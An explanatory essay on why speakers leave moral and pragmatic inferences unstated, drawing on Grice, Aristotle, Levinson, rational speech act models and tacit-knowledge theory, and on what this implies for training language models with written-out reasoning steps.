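# Why people leave pragmatic inference unstated, and what that implies for teaching it to language models

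## What speakers leave unsaid, and what is claimed to follow for language models

Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker means or implies from the words, the context, the speaker's intentions and social norms. Much moral talk seems to depend on it. Suppose a chatbot tells someone, "Brush your teeth with laundry detergent", and a person reading the reply responds with one word, "disagree". Hardly anyone would need to ask why. The example comes from *Pragmatic Inference for Moral Reasoning*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Chen and colleagues on teaching moral reasoning to large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing). They hold that language models don't reliably pick up the reasoning people skip in such cases, so somebody has to write it out for them.

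They break the skipped reasoning into four steps. For the detergent reply, the steps come out roughly like this:

1. Action: the reply tells somebody to scrub their teeth with laundry detergent.
2. Consequence: detergent irritates the mouth, and a person who swallows some may fall ill.
3. Moral concern: making somebody ill goes against care, the wish that others be safe and healthy.
4. Attitude: the reply is in favour of the action.

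"Disagree" follows only after the last step, which is necessary even though it looks redundant. If the reply is changed to "Never brush your teeth with laundry detergent", the action, its consequence and the moral concern all stay the same, but the answer changes to "agree".

Liu and colleagues note that their route to the verdict is one of several. The table that presents their example lists care as the only moral concern, while the caption adds sanctity, the concern with purity. They also attach a rule of thumb, a one-sentence norm that fits the situation: it is harmful to brush teeth with laundry detergent. A speaker who said this would have named the action and hinted at the consequence, and most listeners would ask for nothing more.

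### Recovering a meaning and judging an act

An implicature, a term Paul Grice introduced, is something a speaker conveys without saying it. If one employee asks "Is the new manager honest?" and another answers "Well, she's punctual", the answer conveys doubt about the manager's honesty without stating it. Morally objectionable views are often conveyed this way. In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, a companion paper from an overlapping group, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare an open call to shoot immigrants with the suggestion "let's donate a boat for them to go home". Both express hostility to immigrants, but a program that looks for violent or insulting words will find them only in the call to shoot. Chen and colleagues describe this as a difference in inferential load. An insult such as "idiot" is negative by convention, so a listener recognizes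 it in one step, while "I hardly see your masculinity" requires more inference.

The boat remark and the detergent reply require different things of the listener. Whoever proposes the boat means that immigrants should leave, and a listener who realises this has understood the speaker's meaning. Whoever recommends detergent doesn't mean that it is harmful, so the listener has to know that already and use it to judge the advice. Liu and colleagues call both "pragmatic inference" because they define the ability broadly, as deriving a moral conclusion from social variables such as cultural context, the consequences of behaviour and rules of conduct. The drawback of this broad usage is that evidence that people or models are good at catching implicatures is only indirect evidence of how well they judge conduct.

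To get from each step to the next, the listener needs what the paper calls a metapragmatic link, a connection between a piece of language and a social fact or norm. The simplest example is the link between "thank you" and the norm of politeness. The paper also counts the link between encouraging war and civilian casualties, which rests on the usually unspoken knowledge that wars kill many people. That is a fact about wars more than about speech, and the harm in the detergent case is likewise a fact about detergent, so the term covers ordinary cause and effect as well as norms of conduct. A program that learns from text may learn one kind much better than the other, because manufacturers print warnings about swallowing detergent on the packet, but people are less likely to write down when a missing "thank you" counts as an insult.

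### Moral foundations

The moral concern in the detergent example comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first set out in 2004. They proposed that people share a few evolved sensitivities, that each produces quick flashes of feeling, and that cultures build different moralities from them. The original list had four entries: suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity. Haidt and his collaborators later split hierarchy into loyalty and authority, and then added liberty. Several datasets use the resulting six as labels:

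| Foundation | What a person who cares about it wants |
|---|---|
| Care | Others to be safe, healthy and happy |
| Fairness | Equal or equitable treatment of people and groups |
| Liberty | People to be free to make their own decisions |
| Loyalty | Unity, and members who keep their promises to the group |
| Authority | Respect for roles, duties, privacy, peace and order |
| Sanctity | People and things to be clean, pure and innocent |

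These wordings come from *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a collection of chatbot replies with human moral annotations that also supplied the detergent paper's data. The team wrote its own working definitions because it found no single definition of any foundation in the theory's main texts. People don't apply the labels very consistently either. Human annotators reached 57.3 for care and only 30.8 for sanctity on F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed and wrong labels. So anyone who writes out the step from a consequence to a foundation is often choosing among defensible answers.

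Liu and colleagues acknowledge critics who think the theory oversimplifies moral reasoning, lacks support from neuroscience and misses cultural differences. They reply that the labels help in training language models, whatever their standing as psychology. Haidt also proposed the social intuitionist model, which says that quick intuitions cause most moral judgments and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards, as justification. Liu and colleagues cite that model to support their fourth step, the reply's attitude. But if the model is right, many people who say "disagree" didn't go through four steps.

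### How a language model learns from text

Distributional semantics is the view that one can learn a word's meaning from the words that occur around it. For example, "detergent" appears near "laundry", "stain" and "machine", while "toothpaste" appears near "teeth" and "mint". A program that tracks such patterns over enough text will group both words with other cleaning products but still distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues object that this view treats context as only the surrounding text, leaving out the constraints on the speaker, the speaker's intention and the effect on the listener.

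Language models learn in this spirit, on an enormous scale. In the first stage, pretraining, a model reads text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N, training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to raise

(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. After "Brush your teeth with", a trained model gives "toothpaste" a high probability and "detergent" a low one. That low number alone doesn't amount to knowing that detergent is harmful, because "a tuba" would get a low number too. But the same procedure also covers pages about poisoning, and a model that predicts those pages well has to give "harmful" a high probability in the right places. Next-token prediction can pick up a moral or causal link wherever text contains it. How often text does contain it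 is a separate matter.

Developers next fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Ziems and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned three older pretrained models, GPT-2, BART and T5, to read a question and a chatbot's reply and then write a rule of thumb. Human raters gave the rules from the best GPT-2 version an average relevance of 4.03 out of 5, the same as rules that people had written. The best T5 version scored 4.02, though nearly 28 percent of its rules were irrelevant. Developers of chat assistants usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that people prefer.

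Fine-tuning on moral examples can include the written-out inference or only the verdict. In verdict-only training, an example is the detergent reply followed by "disagree". The longer form adds the action, the consequence, the concern and the attitude, in that order, between the reply and the verdict. Liu and colleagues favour the longer form, and report that small models trained on it judge more accurately than models trained on verdicts alone.

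### The argument for writing the steps down

The argument for expecting this takes up only a few sentences of the paper. It has four premises and a conclusion, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. People commonly give moral verdicts without saying how they reached them. This is a claim about frequency, so counts from conversations and written text can test it.
2. The steps therefore stay tacit: they are at work in the judgment, but nobody puts them into words. Theories of inference bear on this, and so do experiments that ask people for their reasons and check the answers.
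3. People learn the links between language and social norms partly from physical and social experience, and not from language alone. The useful evidence comes from people who have had plenty of language but have missed some of the usual experience.
4. Language models lack that experience. For a model that has learned only from text this is true almost by description, so the informative tests look at whether the lack shows in its answers.
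5. So, for models to learn the links, somebody must put the steps into text. Only training experiments can settle this. They need to compare models that learned from written steps with models that didn't, on cases unlike the training examples.

The paper cites no source for its claims about what speakers do and where people learn the links. Both claims sound plausible. The bigger problem is how the parts of the argument connect.

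Omitting steps from one exchange doesn't show that they are tacit. A speaker who says "disagree" and stops has left them out of that exchange, but they may still appear elsewhere in what people have written, such as advice columns, court judgments, children's books and internet quarrels. A model learns from all of it together. The premise that people learn the links partly from experience also leaves a gap. If they learn them from language too, then language might be enough by itself, or enough for most purposes, and experience might only make learning faster.

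The conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that a model can't work out the links from verdicts alone. A training set might show people rejecting detergent, bleach and paint thinner for brushing their teeth, and accepting toothpaste, baking soda and plain water, without giving reasons. A learner that already knows something about these substances could still find the pattern. It could also settle on a worse one, such as rejecting anything that people keep under the sink, which would produce the right verdicts in training and wrong ones later. Written steps might prevent that, or the model might learn to produce sentences about consequences and care while still reaching its verdicts as it did before.

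Liu and colleagues also give a rationale in the same paper that fits poorly with the claim about missing experience. They cite Yang and others for the view that language models already have knowledge of social variables and need to get better at using it. If so, models can acquire this knowledge without a body or a social life, and written steps give them practice in using it. The training procedure also suggests this, because the steps were written by another language model, DeepSeek, which was given the correct labels but had no more bodily or social experience than the models being trained. The written steps may still be useful, but this evidence weakens the idea that they work by replacing experience.

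### Three things "unstated" can mean

Whether anyone can write the steps down depends on why they went unstated in the first place.

Speakers often leave out a step that they could state. A woman hears that her neighbour has read his daughter's diary, and says "that's awful". If asked why, she'll say that the girl had a right to keep it private. The detergent verdict is presumably another example, since most adults could explain that detergent is bad for you.

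Ziems and colleagues provide some evidence that people can state norms when asked. Their 186 annotators produced 99,000 distinct rules of thumb for 38,000 exchanges with chatbots. The annotators had been trained, had passed a test and could search a bank of sample rules, all of which may have made the task easier. Also, a person's ability to supply a fitting rule doesn't show that the rule produced her judgment.

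The corpus is also an odd source of unexplained verdicts, because each annotator wrote a rule before marking whether the chatbot's reply agreed or disagreed with it. One chatbot, asked about smoking marijuana illegally, replied that it smoked to relax. That reply disagrees with "Breaking the law is wrong" and agrees with "It's okay to try recreational drugs". The label "disagree" therefore records a conflict with a norm the annotator had just written. Liu and colleagues treat the label as a verdict on the reply itself, and they keep only the 26 percent of samples on which all annotators agreed. That should remove most cases like the marijuana reply, but the annotators still wrote the norm before they gave the label.

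Speakers may also be unable to report a step in their reasoning because they are unaware that it shaped their judgment. For example, a voter might call it unforgivable that a politician from another party lied about his expenses, but dismiss the same lie from a politician in his own party. Asked for his reasons, he sincerely cites honesty and public money and does not mention party. A researcher who recorded his explanation would miss the role of party. She could find it only by changing the politician's party and seeing whether the voter's verdict changed.

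Sometimes there may be no separate step to state. Someone who watches a man kick a dog for fun sees at once that it is cruel, much as she recognises a friend's face without checking each feature. Years of examples may have trained that response without her ever thinking "this causes pain, and causing pain for fun is wrong". She can give that argument afterwards, and it may be a good justification, but she would be composing it then. Psychologists use the term "moral dumbfounding" for cases where people stick to a moral verdict but can't find any reason for it. That pattern alone could come from a hidden step or from the absence of one.

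The proposal to write the steps down means something different depending on why they are unstated. If speakers know the steps but omit them, researchers can collect them by asking. If the steps are hidden from the speakers themselves, researchers need experiments, because speakers' own accounts may mislead. If there were no steps, the written chain is an invention, and its value depends entirely on what a model learns from it. Liu and colleagues don't say which case they mean when they write that the inferences stay non-verbal. They do say that no linguistic theory defines a proper pragmatic inference for a language model, and that they borrowed their steps from theories of human judgment without assuming that these carry over to models. They test the four steps by checking whether models do better with them, and a chain could pass that test even if no person had ever reasoned that way.

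## Theories of why the inference stays unstated

A woman hears that her neighbour has read his daughter's diary and says "that's awful." She could explain why, but usually nobody asks her to. Explanations of why people leave such reasons unstated go back to Aristotle. Most start with the listener, who already knows what was left unsaid or can easily work it out.

### Leaving out what the listener can add

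In the *Rhetoric*, which the digital library Perseus offers in English, Aristotle describes the enthymeme, the form that a deduction takes in public speaking. It often has fewer premises than a full deduction, because a speaker doesn't have to mention what the audience already knows. Someone who wants to prove that the athlete Dorieus won a contest with a crown as its prize only has to say that he won at the Olympic games. Written out, the argument has three lines:

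1. Dorieus won at the Olympic games.
2. The prize at the Olympic games is a crown.
3. So Dorieus won a contest in which the prize was a crown.

Everybody knew line 2, so the speaker could drop it. Aristotle also assumed that the judge of a speech was a simple person who couldn't follow many steps, so the speaker leaves things out partly for the audience's sake. Someone who says only "Disagree" about the detergent advice goes further, giving the conclusion and dropping every premise.

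A short argument can still be complete, though. Introductions to logic often define an enthymeme as an abbreviated syllogism, but Braet (1999) pointed out that specialists were still arguing about what Aristotle meant by the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brevity of the Enthymeme* gives the example that the Scythians have no flute players because they have no vines. A speaker could make this argument valid by adding that flute players live only where there is wine, but that premise persuades nobody because it is far from obvious. He could then explain that flute playing needs lively parties, which need drunk guests, who need wine, but his listeners already accept those steps. Aristotle advises starting from a better premise. Anyone who writes out a moral inference has the same problem, because they can state every step and still start from the wrong premise.

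In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) built a general theory of conversation around what listeners can work out. He proposed that people talking to each other normally expect cooperation, and he listed maxims that a cooperative speaker follows. Under his maxims of quantity, speakers should say as much as the exchange requires and no more, though he wasn't sure the second part was needed because his maxim of relevance might already cover it. In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't add that the garage may be open and have petrol to sell. The driver can assume this because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant.

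This works only if both of them have the same background knowledge and each assumes that the other has it. Linguists call this shared knowledge common ground. In an example from Levinson's *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics* (2024), one person offers coffee and the other replies, "I need to sleep". The listener can understand this as a no only by adding that coffee is a stimulant and that stimulants interfere with sleep. As with Dorieus, the missing premises are ordinary facts about the world.

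Levinson also explains why speakers would want to rely so heavily on common ground. Speech is slow, with a physical maximum of about seven or eight syllables a second, and finding and saying a single word takes more than half a second. Understanding is much faster, since people can easily follow a recording of fast speech played at three times its original speed. A speaker therefore gains by saying little and letting the listener infer the rest.

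Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) studied 17 languages in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* and put the average information rate of speech at about 39 bits a second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research organisation CNRS, the rates are similar because speakers of languages with less informative syllables talk faster. A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language. Reaching 39 bits a second takes nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, and about five at 8 bits each. As Levinson warns, these bits measure how hard the next syllable is to predict and are a poor measure of how much meaning gets across.

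The four steps behind the detergent verdict take nearly 70 syllables to say in plain English. At six syllables a second, saying them takes more than eleven seconds, compared with half a second for "disagree". Most people type more slowly than they speak, so the same pressure to be brief presumably applies to chat messages and forum posts. It should apply less to manuals and court judgments, whose writers have the time and a reason to spell things out.

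Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on the speed of speech. They write M for the meaning that the speaker intends and C for the context, and they measure the listener's uncertainty about M as entropy, the average number of bits needed to settle which meaning it is. If the context gives any information about the meaning, then

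H[M] > H[M | C]

which is to say that the listener is less uncertain with the context than without it. Suppose a remark could have four equally likely meanings, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty, and the situation rules out two of them. One bit is left. A speaker who supplies both bits has wasted one, so efficient language will look ambiguous to anybody who sees it out of context.

The proof assumes that speaker and listener have similar expectations and are equally able to use the context. A stranger who reads "that's awful" in a transcript, with the story about the diary cut off, can't use the context as the original listener could. A language model often has the surrounding words but not the physical setting, the tone of voice or what the two people said to each other last week. Some of what speakers leave out may therefore be impossible to recover from a given text, however able the reader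 is.

How much effort inference takes for the listener is still debatable. Piantadosi and colleagues adopt Levinson's earlier claim that it takes little mental effort, and they judge real confusion rare enough to ignore as an approximation. But *Context, Content, and the Occasional Costs of Implicature Computation* (2019) describes cases in which an inference does take effort, such as strengthening "some" to "not all", and others that show the opposite pattern. Speakers also misjudge what their listeners know. They tend to add the missing information when a listener looks confused, usually a little at a time. In Levinson's example, the speaker tries "Ben", then Ben's surname, then the fact that he lives in the flat upstairs.

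### Social reasons for saying less

Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because people with plenty of time also leave their reasons unstated. One cause is that stating a reason can convey something the speaker doesn't mean. Suppose a dinner guest asks whether the fish is fresh, and the host replies that it is certainly fresh, shows the receipt and mentions the temperature of the fridge. The extra detail probably makes the guest more worried about the fish. Grice discusses this pattern, in which someone answers a plain question but also insists that the answer is certain and gives evidence for it. If the speaker added this information unintentionally, the listener may doubt that the speaker is so sure. If the speaker added it on purpose, the speaker implies that the matter is controversial. Similarly, a parent who says "I don't hit my children, because hitting hurts and it is bad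 to hurt people" has said nothing false, but she sounds as though she had considered hitting them.

People also expect explanations mainly for conduct that departs from a norm. In their 1968 article "Accounts", the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman defined an account as a statement that explains unexpected or improper behaviour. A man who misses his brother's wedding has to say why, while the guests who attend don't have to explain why they came.

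Asking people to explain the obvious can even offend them. Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who studied the unspoken rules of everyday life, had his students ask people they knew to clarify ordinary remarks. In one case from his *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), a woman told a student that she had had a flat tyre, and he asked what she meant. She looked stunned for a moment, then angrily told him that a flat tyre is a flat tyre and that it was a crazy question.

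If this is how people behave, the reasons they state are a skewed sample. They will give many reasons for breaking promises, skipping funerals and eating meat, but few for not poisoning someone. Counts of what people write can show how strong the skew is. A learner would find more moral reasoning about cases on which people disagree than about the verdicts nearly everyone shares.

Speakers sometimes leave a step unstated so that they can deny it. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter praises only the pupil's English and attendance. Readers will conclude that the pupil is no good at philosophy, which the teacher evidently wanted them to know but didn't want to put on paper. Levinson mentions Donald Trump telling an audience of police not to be "too nice" to people they arrest. Trump's press secretary later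 had to deny that he had meant officers to rough them up.

The suggestion that people should donate a boat for immigrants to go home works in the same way, because the speaker can claim to be offering help. An annotator who writes out the inference attributes to the speaker a view he took care not to state. She may well be right about what he meant, but he can still disown it, which makes this quite different from filling in a fact about Olympic prizes.

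### How much a listener can recover

Rational speech act models quantify what a listener can infer from a speaker's choice of words. The listener considers what a sensible speaker would have said in each possible situation, then reasons backwards from what the speaker did say. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, present the basic version with a class of students who have taken a test. In a simplified version of their example, the speaker knows the results, and there are only two possibilities, which the listener considers equally likely: all the students passed, or some passed and some failed. The speaker can say "some passed" or "all passed", and neither takes any effort.

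The calculation starts with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. This listener learns nothing new from "some passed", because it is true in both situations (if all passed, then some did). "All passed" is true in only one of them.

| What happened | Literal listener's belief after "some" | Literal listener's belief after "all" |
|---|---|---|
| All passed | 1/2 | 1 |
| Some but not all passed | 1/2 | 0 |

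The model then adds a speaker who wants that listener to end up with the right belief. Bergen and colleagues score each message by the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the truth after hearing it, minus a penalty for using that message. If there are no penalties and the usual rule for turning scores into choices takes its simplest form, the speaker picks each message in proportion to the listener's probability for the truth, shown in the table.

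- If all passed, "some" has weight 1/2 and "all" has weight 1. The weights add up to 3/2, so she says "some" with probability (1/2) ÷ (3/2) = 1/3 and "all" with probability 2/3.
- If only some passed, "all" has weight 0, so she says "some" with probability 1.

A real listener, who knows how such a speaker chooses, now hears "some passed" and applies Bayes' rule:

P(not all | "some") = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = (1/2) ÷ (2/3) = 3/4

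So the listener's belief that somebody failed rises from 1/2 to 3/4, although the speaker never mentioned a failure. The inference is stronger when the speaker cares more about choosing the better message. If she squares the weights before choosing, she says "some" only one time in five when everybody passed, and the listener's belief rises to 5/6.

The listener has to be right about which words the speaker would have used. In 1990 the crew of Avianca Flight 052 told air traffic control repeatedly that they needed priority and were running out of fuel, but they never said "emergency". As Levinson tells it, the controllers assumed from the missing word that the situation wasn't critical. The plane crashed on Long Island and 73 people died. The controllers reasoned the way people do when they go from "some" to "not all", and this would have worked with a crew that used the stronger word whenever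 it applied.

A bare moral verdict gives the listener much less to work with. Suppose she thinks that anyone who rejects the detergent advice does so because it is harmful (probability 9/10) or because it is disgusting (1/10). The speaker would say "disagree" in either case, so the calculation becomes

P(harm | "disagree") = (9/10 × 1) ÷ (9/10 × 1 + 1/10 × 1) = 9/10

and her belief about the reason hasn't moved. She has learned that the speaker rejects the advice, and the reason she fills in comes entirely from what she believed beforehand. "Some" conveys "not all" because the speaker could have said "all" and didn't. With "disagree" there is no such contrast between one reason and another. A learner without the listener's background couldn't get the reason out of this one verdict at all. It might do better with many verdicts, because harm and disgust don't always go together. Drinking from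 a brand-new toilet bowl is revolting and harmless, and a person's verdict on it would tell the two reasons apart.

The modeller also has to supply the list of possible situations and messages. Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* describes extensions in which the listener also reasons about the speaker's goals and use of words, and these capture some cases of irony, hyperbole and metaphor. When an implicature depends on the particular occasion, though, Levinson thinks nobody really understands how a listener finds the intended meaning among so many candidates in a few hundred milliseconds.

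### Whether anybody performs the inference

The calculation shows that a listener could reason from "some" to "not all", but not that listeners actually do, and it shows even less about speakers.

Grice imagines somebody asking how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and being told that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Grice then writes out how the listener might interpret this answer. The remark about prison looks irrelevant, but the speaker seems to be cooperating. The remark would be relevant if the speaker thought the friend might be dishonest. The speaker knows that the listener can see this, so he is implying that the friend might be dishonest.

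Grice requires every conversational implicature to be "capable of being worked out". A listener may grasp it by intuition, without going through an argument, but there must be an argument that could replace the intuition. If there isn't one, Grice counts the implicature as conventional, meaning that it belongs to the words themselves (as "therefore" conveys that one thing follows from another).

Grice's definition guarantees that anyone who wants to write down an implicature has something to write, but there may be more than one candidate. The remark about prison might mean that the friend is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice accepts that the list of explanations may be open-ended, in which case what the speaker conveyed is indeterminate. A written version that settles on one explanation is more definite than the remark was.

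Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory is a theory of what happens in the listener's head. It treats understanding as a special case of how minds handle information generally. Levinson (1989), in *A review of Relevance*, called the book that introduced it bold and highly controversial. In *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, Sperber and Wilson (2002) agree with most of the field that interpretation is non-demonstrative inference, which means that the evidence supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it. But they think a specialised mental mechanism makes this inference, quickly and without reflection. It tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first that is relevant enough. An interpretation is more relevant the more useful conclusions it yields and the less effort it takes.

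When someone offered coffee says that she needs to sleep, the listener first thinks that coffee keeps people awake. That is enough for him to take her reply as a refusal, so he stops there. He doesn't set out premises or check whether she might have been asking for decaf.

A fast inference may still have steps. Sperber (1994), in *Understanding verbal understanding*, argues that communication requires thoughts about thoughts, several layers deep. A speaker wants her listener to recognise that she wants him to believe something, and the listener has to represent that intention, which adds another layer. Sperber says each layer may play a part in the inference even if people aren't conscious of it. If he is right, researchers might be able to discover and write down the structure of an inference that the person who made it couldn't report.

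The inference may also go unstated because it has little structure to state. Levinson compares two explanations of how people recognise what a remark is for. In a telephone call he discusses, the caller asks whether a friend is going to Bertrand's party, and the friend offers her a lift. On one explanation, the friend reasoned back from the question to what the caller wanted. But goals lie behind other goals, and this explanation doesn't show why the friend would stop before wondering why the caller wants to go to the party. Such reasoning also seems too slow, since brain recordings suggest that listeners can recognise what kind of act a remark performs within its first syllable or two.

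The alternative is that people have learned a huge network of associations between wordings, situations and actions, so that "Can you reach the butter?" counts as a request simply because it is familiar. Levinson grants that current AI language systems show how much association can do. He doubts that it explains how people understand each other, because these systems need vast amounts of training data, and children, who hear far less, don't seem to make the mistakes he would expect. People also understand remarks they can't have heard often. Suppose a woman looking for a flat mentions that she has a dog, and the landlord says he is sorry. Both understand that the dog disqualifies her, though neither has stated a rule about pets.

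Most of this work studies listeners, while the argument for giving models written steps begins with people who deliver verdicts. Speakers may reason even less than listeners do. The passer-by who mentions the garage has to think of the garage, but he may never think about whether it is open. A driver who works out that it must be open has found what makes the answer helpful, and he could be right about that even if the passer-by never reasoned that way. Likewise, a listener who hears "disagree" and thinks of harm has found a reason that would justify the verdict, whether or not the speaker used it.

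### Whether a tacit inference can be written down

Several philosophers and sociologists have argued that even when a speaker did make an inference, in some sense, and would gladly share it, it may be impossible to write down in full. Their arguments are often mentioned together, but they have different consequences for someone preparing training text.

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts two statements from geometry:

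- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.

Achilles expects the Tortoise also to accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise says he doesn't yet see why he should, so Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. He would first need D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then another such statement after D, without end.

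The same problem arises with detergent. Suppose someone accepts that detergent makes people ill and that it is wrong to make people ill, but won't conclude that the advice to brush with it is wrong. Adding "if those two things are true, the advice is wrong" gives her another sentence to accept without giving her any more reason to draw the conclusion. So at some point a reasoner has to go from the premises to the conclusion without consulting a further statement.

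A written inference can still serve a learner as a demonstration, like a worked example in a maths lesson, rather than as another premise. The sentences Achilles adds to his notebook leave the Tortoise unchanged, but training changes a model so that it gives more probability to this sort of conclusion after this sort of premise. Carroll's dialogue gives no reason to expect that the model will then make the inference in new cases, or that it won't.

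In his 1953 paper "Inference and Meaning", Wilfrid Sellars argued that an inference such as "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" can be good as it stands, because of what "rain", "streets" and "wet" mean to people who know how to use them. Logicians usually say that the speaker left out the premise "If it rains, the streets get wet", but Sellars questioned whether any premise is missing. Philosophers call this kind of inference material because it depends on the content of the words and not on logical form alone.

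Robert Brandom developed the idea and applied it to decisions about what to do. In one example from *Articulating Reasons* (2000), a speaker reasons roughly that repeating some gossip would harm someone and do no good, so she won't repeat it. The usual reading adds a hidden premise, such as a wish not to harm people. Brandom thinks the speaker may simply be treating this kind of inference as a good one. She can use a word like "should" to say openly that she endorses such inferences, and other people can then challenge her.

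Brandom also points out that additional information can spoil a good material inference. A dry match will light if I strike it, but not in a room without oxygen. Moral inferences have the same weakness. "It is wrong to make people ill" supports the detergent verdict well enough, but a doctor who gives chemotherapy also makes people ill. To repair the rule, a writer would have to add consent, then expected benefit, then something about unconscious patients. Aristotle similarly said that arguments about human action mostly rest on what is only generally true.

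A defender of hidden premises can reasonably reply that somebody who stopped believing that rain makes streets wet would stop inferring wet streets from rain, so the belief must have contributed to the inference. Brandom's side can answer that having this belief largely consists in being ready to draw that conclusion. The two sides may therefore be describing one ability in different words, and a learner needs the ability under either description. It does seem doubtful that a rule of thumb attached to a verdict is the exact premise from which the speaker reasoned. The rule can still be a fair statement of what she endorses, as long as people allow for exceptions when they apply it.

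Garfinkel ran into a more practical obstacle in an exercise also reported in *Studies in Ethnomethodology*. He asked students to write down an everyday conversation on the left side of a sheet and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. In one conversation, a husband tells his wife that Dana managed to put a penny in a parking meter that day without being picked up. On the right, the student explains that Dana is their four-year-old son, that the husband was bringing him home from nursery school, and that until then the boy had always needed lifting to reach the meter.

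The students found the left side easy and the right side much harder. Garfinkel kept asking for more accuracy and clarity. When he finally told them to assume that he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up and complained that the task was impossible. Writing more wouldn't have helped, because each explanation used words and assumptions that also needed explaining.

The exercise is strong evidence against complete explicitness, but the students failed only when they had to write for a reader with no background knowledge. The right-hand column had become useful long before that, since anyone who reads that Dana is four understands the remark much better. How much a writer has to spell out depends on what the reader already knows. If language models have the social knowledge that Liu and colleagues credit them with, they know far more than the reader Garfinkel asked his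 students to imagine.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, held that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a million, he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), and usually can't say how. His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) contains a better test of what writing can do, because there he gives the rule that cyclists follow. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, along a curve. For a given angle of tilt, the curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed:

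curvature ∝ 1 ÷ speed²

To correct the same tilt at twice the speed, a cyclist needs a quarter of the curvature. Few cyclists know this, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride, so being able to state a skill correctly is different from having it. The same may be true of a model that has learned to write about harm and care. Still, Polanyi thought rules could guide people who were able to fit them into a practice they already had, and a model that has read a great deal of moral talk may have something like such a practice.

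Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thought that writers on the subject had run together several reasons why knowledge stays tacit. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he separates three kinds:

| Kind | Why it stays tacit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | People could state it, but they keep it secret, don't realise that others lack it, or never find the occasion | A laboratory trick that nobody thought to mention in the published paper |
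| Somatic | It lies in the workings of the body and brain | Balancing on a bicycle |
| Collective | It belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living there | Riding the bicycle through traffic, where one has to judge what other road users will expect |

Collins knew the relational kind from his own fieldwork. In the early 1970s he studied groups of physicists who were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of them succeeded from written sources alone, and those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Some of the missing details were easy to state once somebody knew that they mattered. The detergent and diary verdicts seem to rest mostly on relational knowledge, so the proposal to write the steps down is sensible for them, at least where the learner doesn't already have those steps.

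Somatic knowledge is less of an obstacle than the bicycle example suggests, because engineers can use explicit equations to build a machine that balances, even though those equations don't help a child learn to ride. If some quick moral reactions are similar, a written description of them might help build a system that reacts the same way, even if the description doesn't match the process people go through when they react.

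Collins saw the real difficulty in collective knowledge. Whether a missing "thank you" counts as an insult depends on the group, the occasion and the year, and people keep up with this by taking part. He thought nobody knew how to build a machine that could do the same. That is partly a claim about how such knowledge can be acquired, which the typology can't settle. Evidence about people and models that learned mostly from language bears on it more directly. Written advice can still be useful if Collins is right. A foreign guest whose host tells him to take off his shoes at the door will get through the evening better for knowing this, even though the host has left out nearly everything about how dinner works in that country.

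## Experiments on whether people can report the reasons for their moral judgments

When someone explains why she called an act wrong, her answer needs checking, as did the answer of the voter who judged a politician's lie by the politician's party. Psychologists often check such answers by changing one feature of the situation.

### Explaining an ordinary choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, tested whether people can report the reasons for their choices, mostly choices that had nothing to do with morality. In what was presented as a consumer survey, they showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone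 denied it.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

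Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the process behind a response, so they explain the response using general ideas about what causes what. In one of their experiments, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted nearly the same effect. The readers apparently knew no more about how the description had affected them than an outsider could guess.

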